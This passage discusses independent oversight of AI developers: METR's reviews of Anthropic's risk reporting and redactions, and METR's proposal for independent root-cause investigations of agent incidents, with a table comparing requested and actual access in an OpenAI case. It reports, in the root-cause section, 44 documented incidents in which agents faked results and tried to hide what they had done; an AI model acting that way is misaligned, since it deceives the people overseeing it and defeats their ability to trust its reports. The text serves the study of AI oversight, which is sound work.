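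METR's work with Anthropic shows that an evaluator can gain access to more evidence while being allowed to publish less of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) then reported much wider access in October. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material. That is much better than silent removal, but the public must rely on METR's account of what the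 evidence showed.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that AI companies systematically record incidents in which agents clearly violate developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers, including faked results and attempts by agents to hide what they had done.

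The investigators would try to establish what motives drove the behaviour and how training had produced them. They would also ask whether the agent would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause. The access at OpenAI fell well short of what such an investigation requires.

| What METR asks for | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
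| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

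METR has relevant experience but also an interest in the proposal, since it would probably carry out some of these investigations itself. The case for the proposal is still strong, because a transcript can show what an agent did, and sometimes what it was thinking, but not how it came to think that way. Outside investigators might be able to find that out by experimenting on the model and its training.

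The proposal leaves developers with much of the control unless someone else helps decide which incidents are serious enough for outside review. A company could record 50 incidents and open only the mildest to outsiders. A protected incident register, with regular commitments sent to a regulator, would make it harder to remove an entry later, though the company could still leave an incident out. Commitments to the transcripts would let investigators check for themselves that they had received the originals.

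METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Developers would therefore have to preserve the logs, the test environment and the model as soon as they suspected an incident, often before anyone knew whether it was serious enough to investigate.
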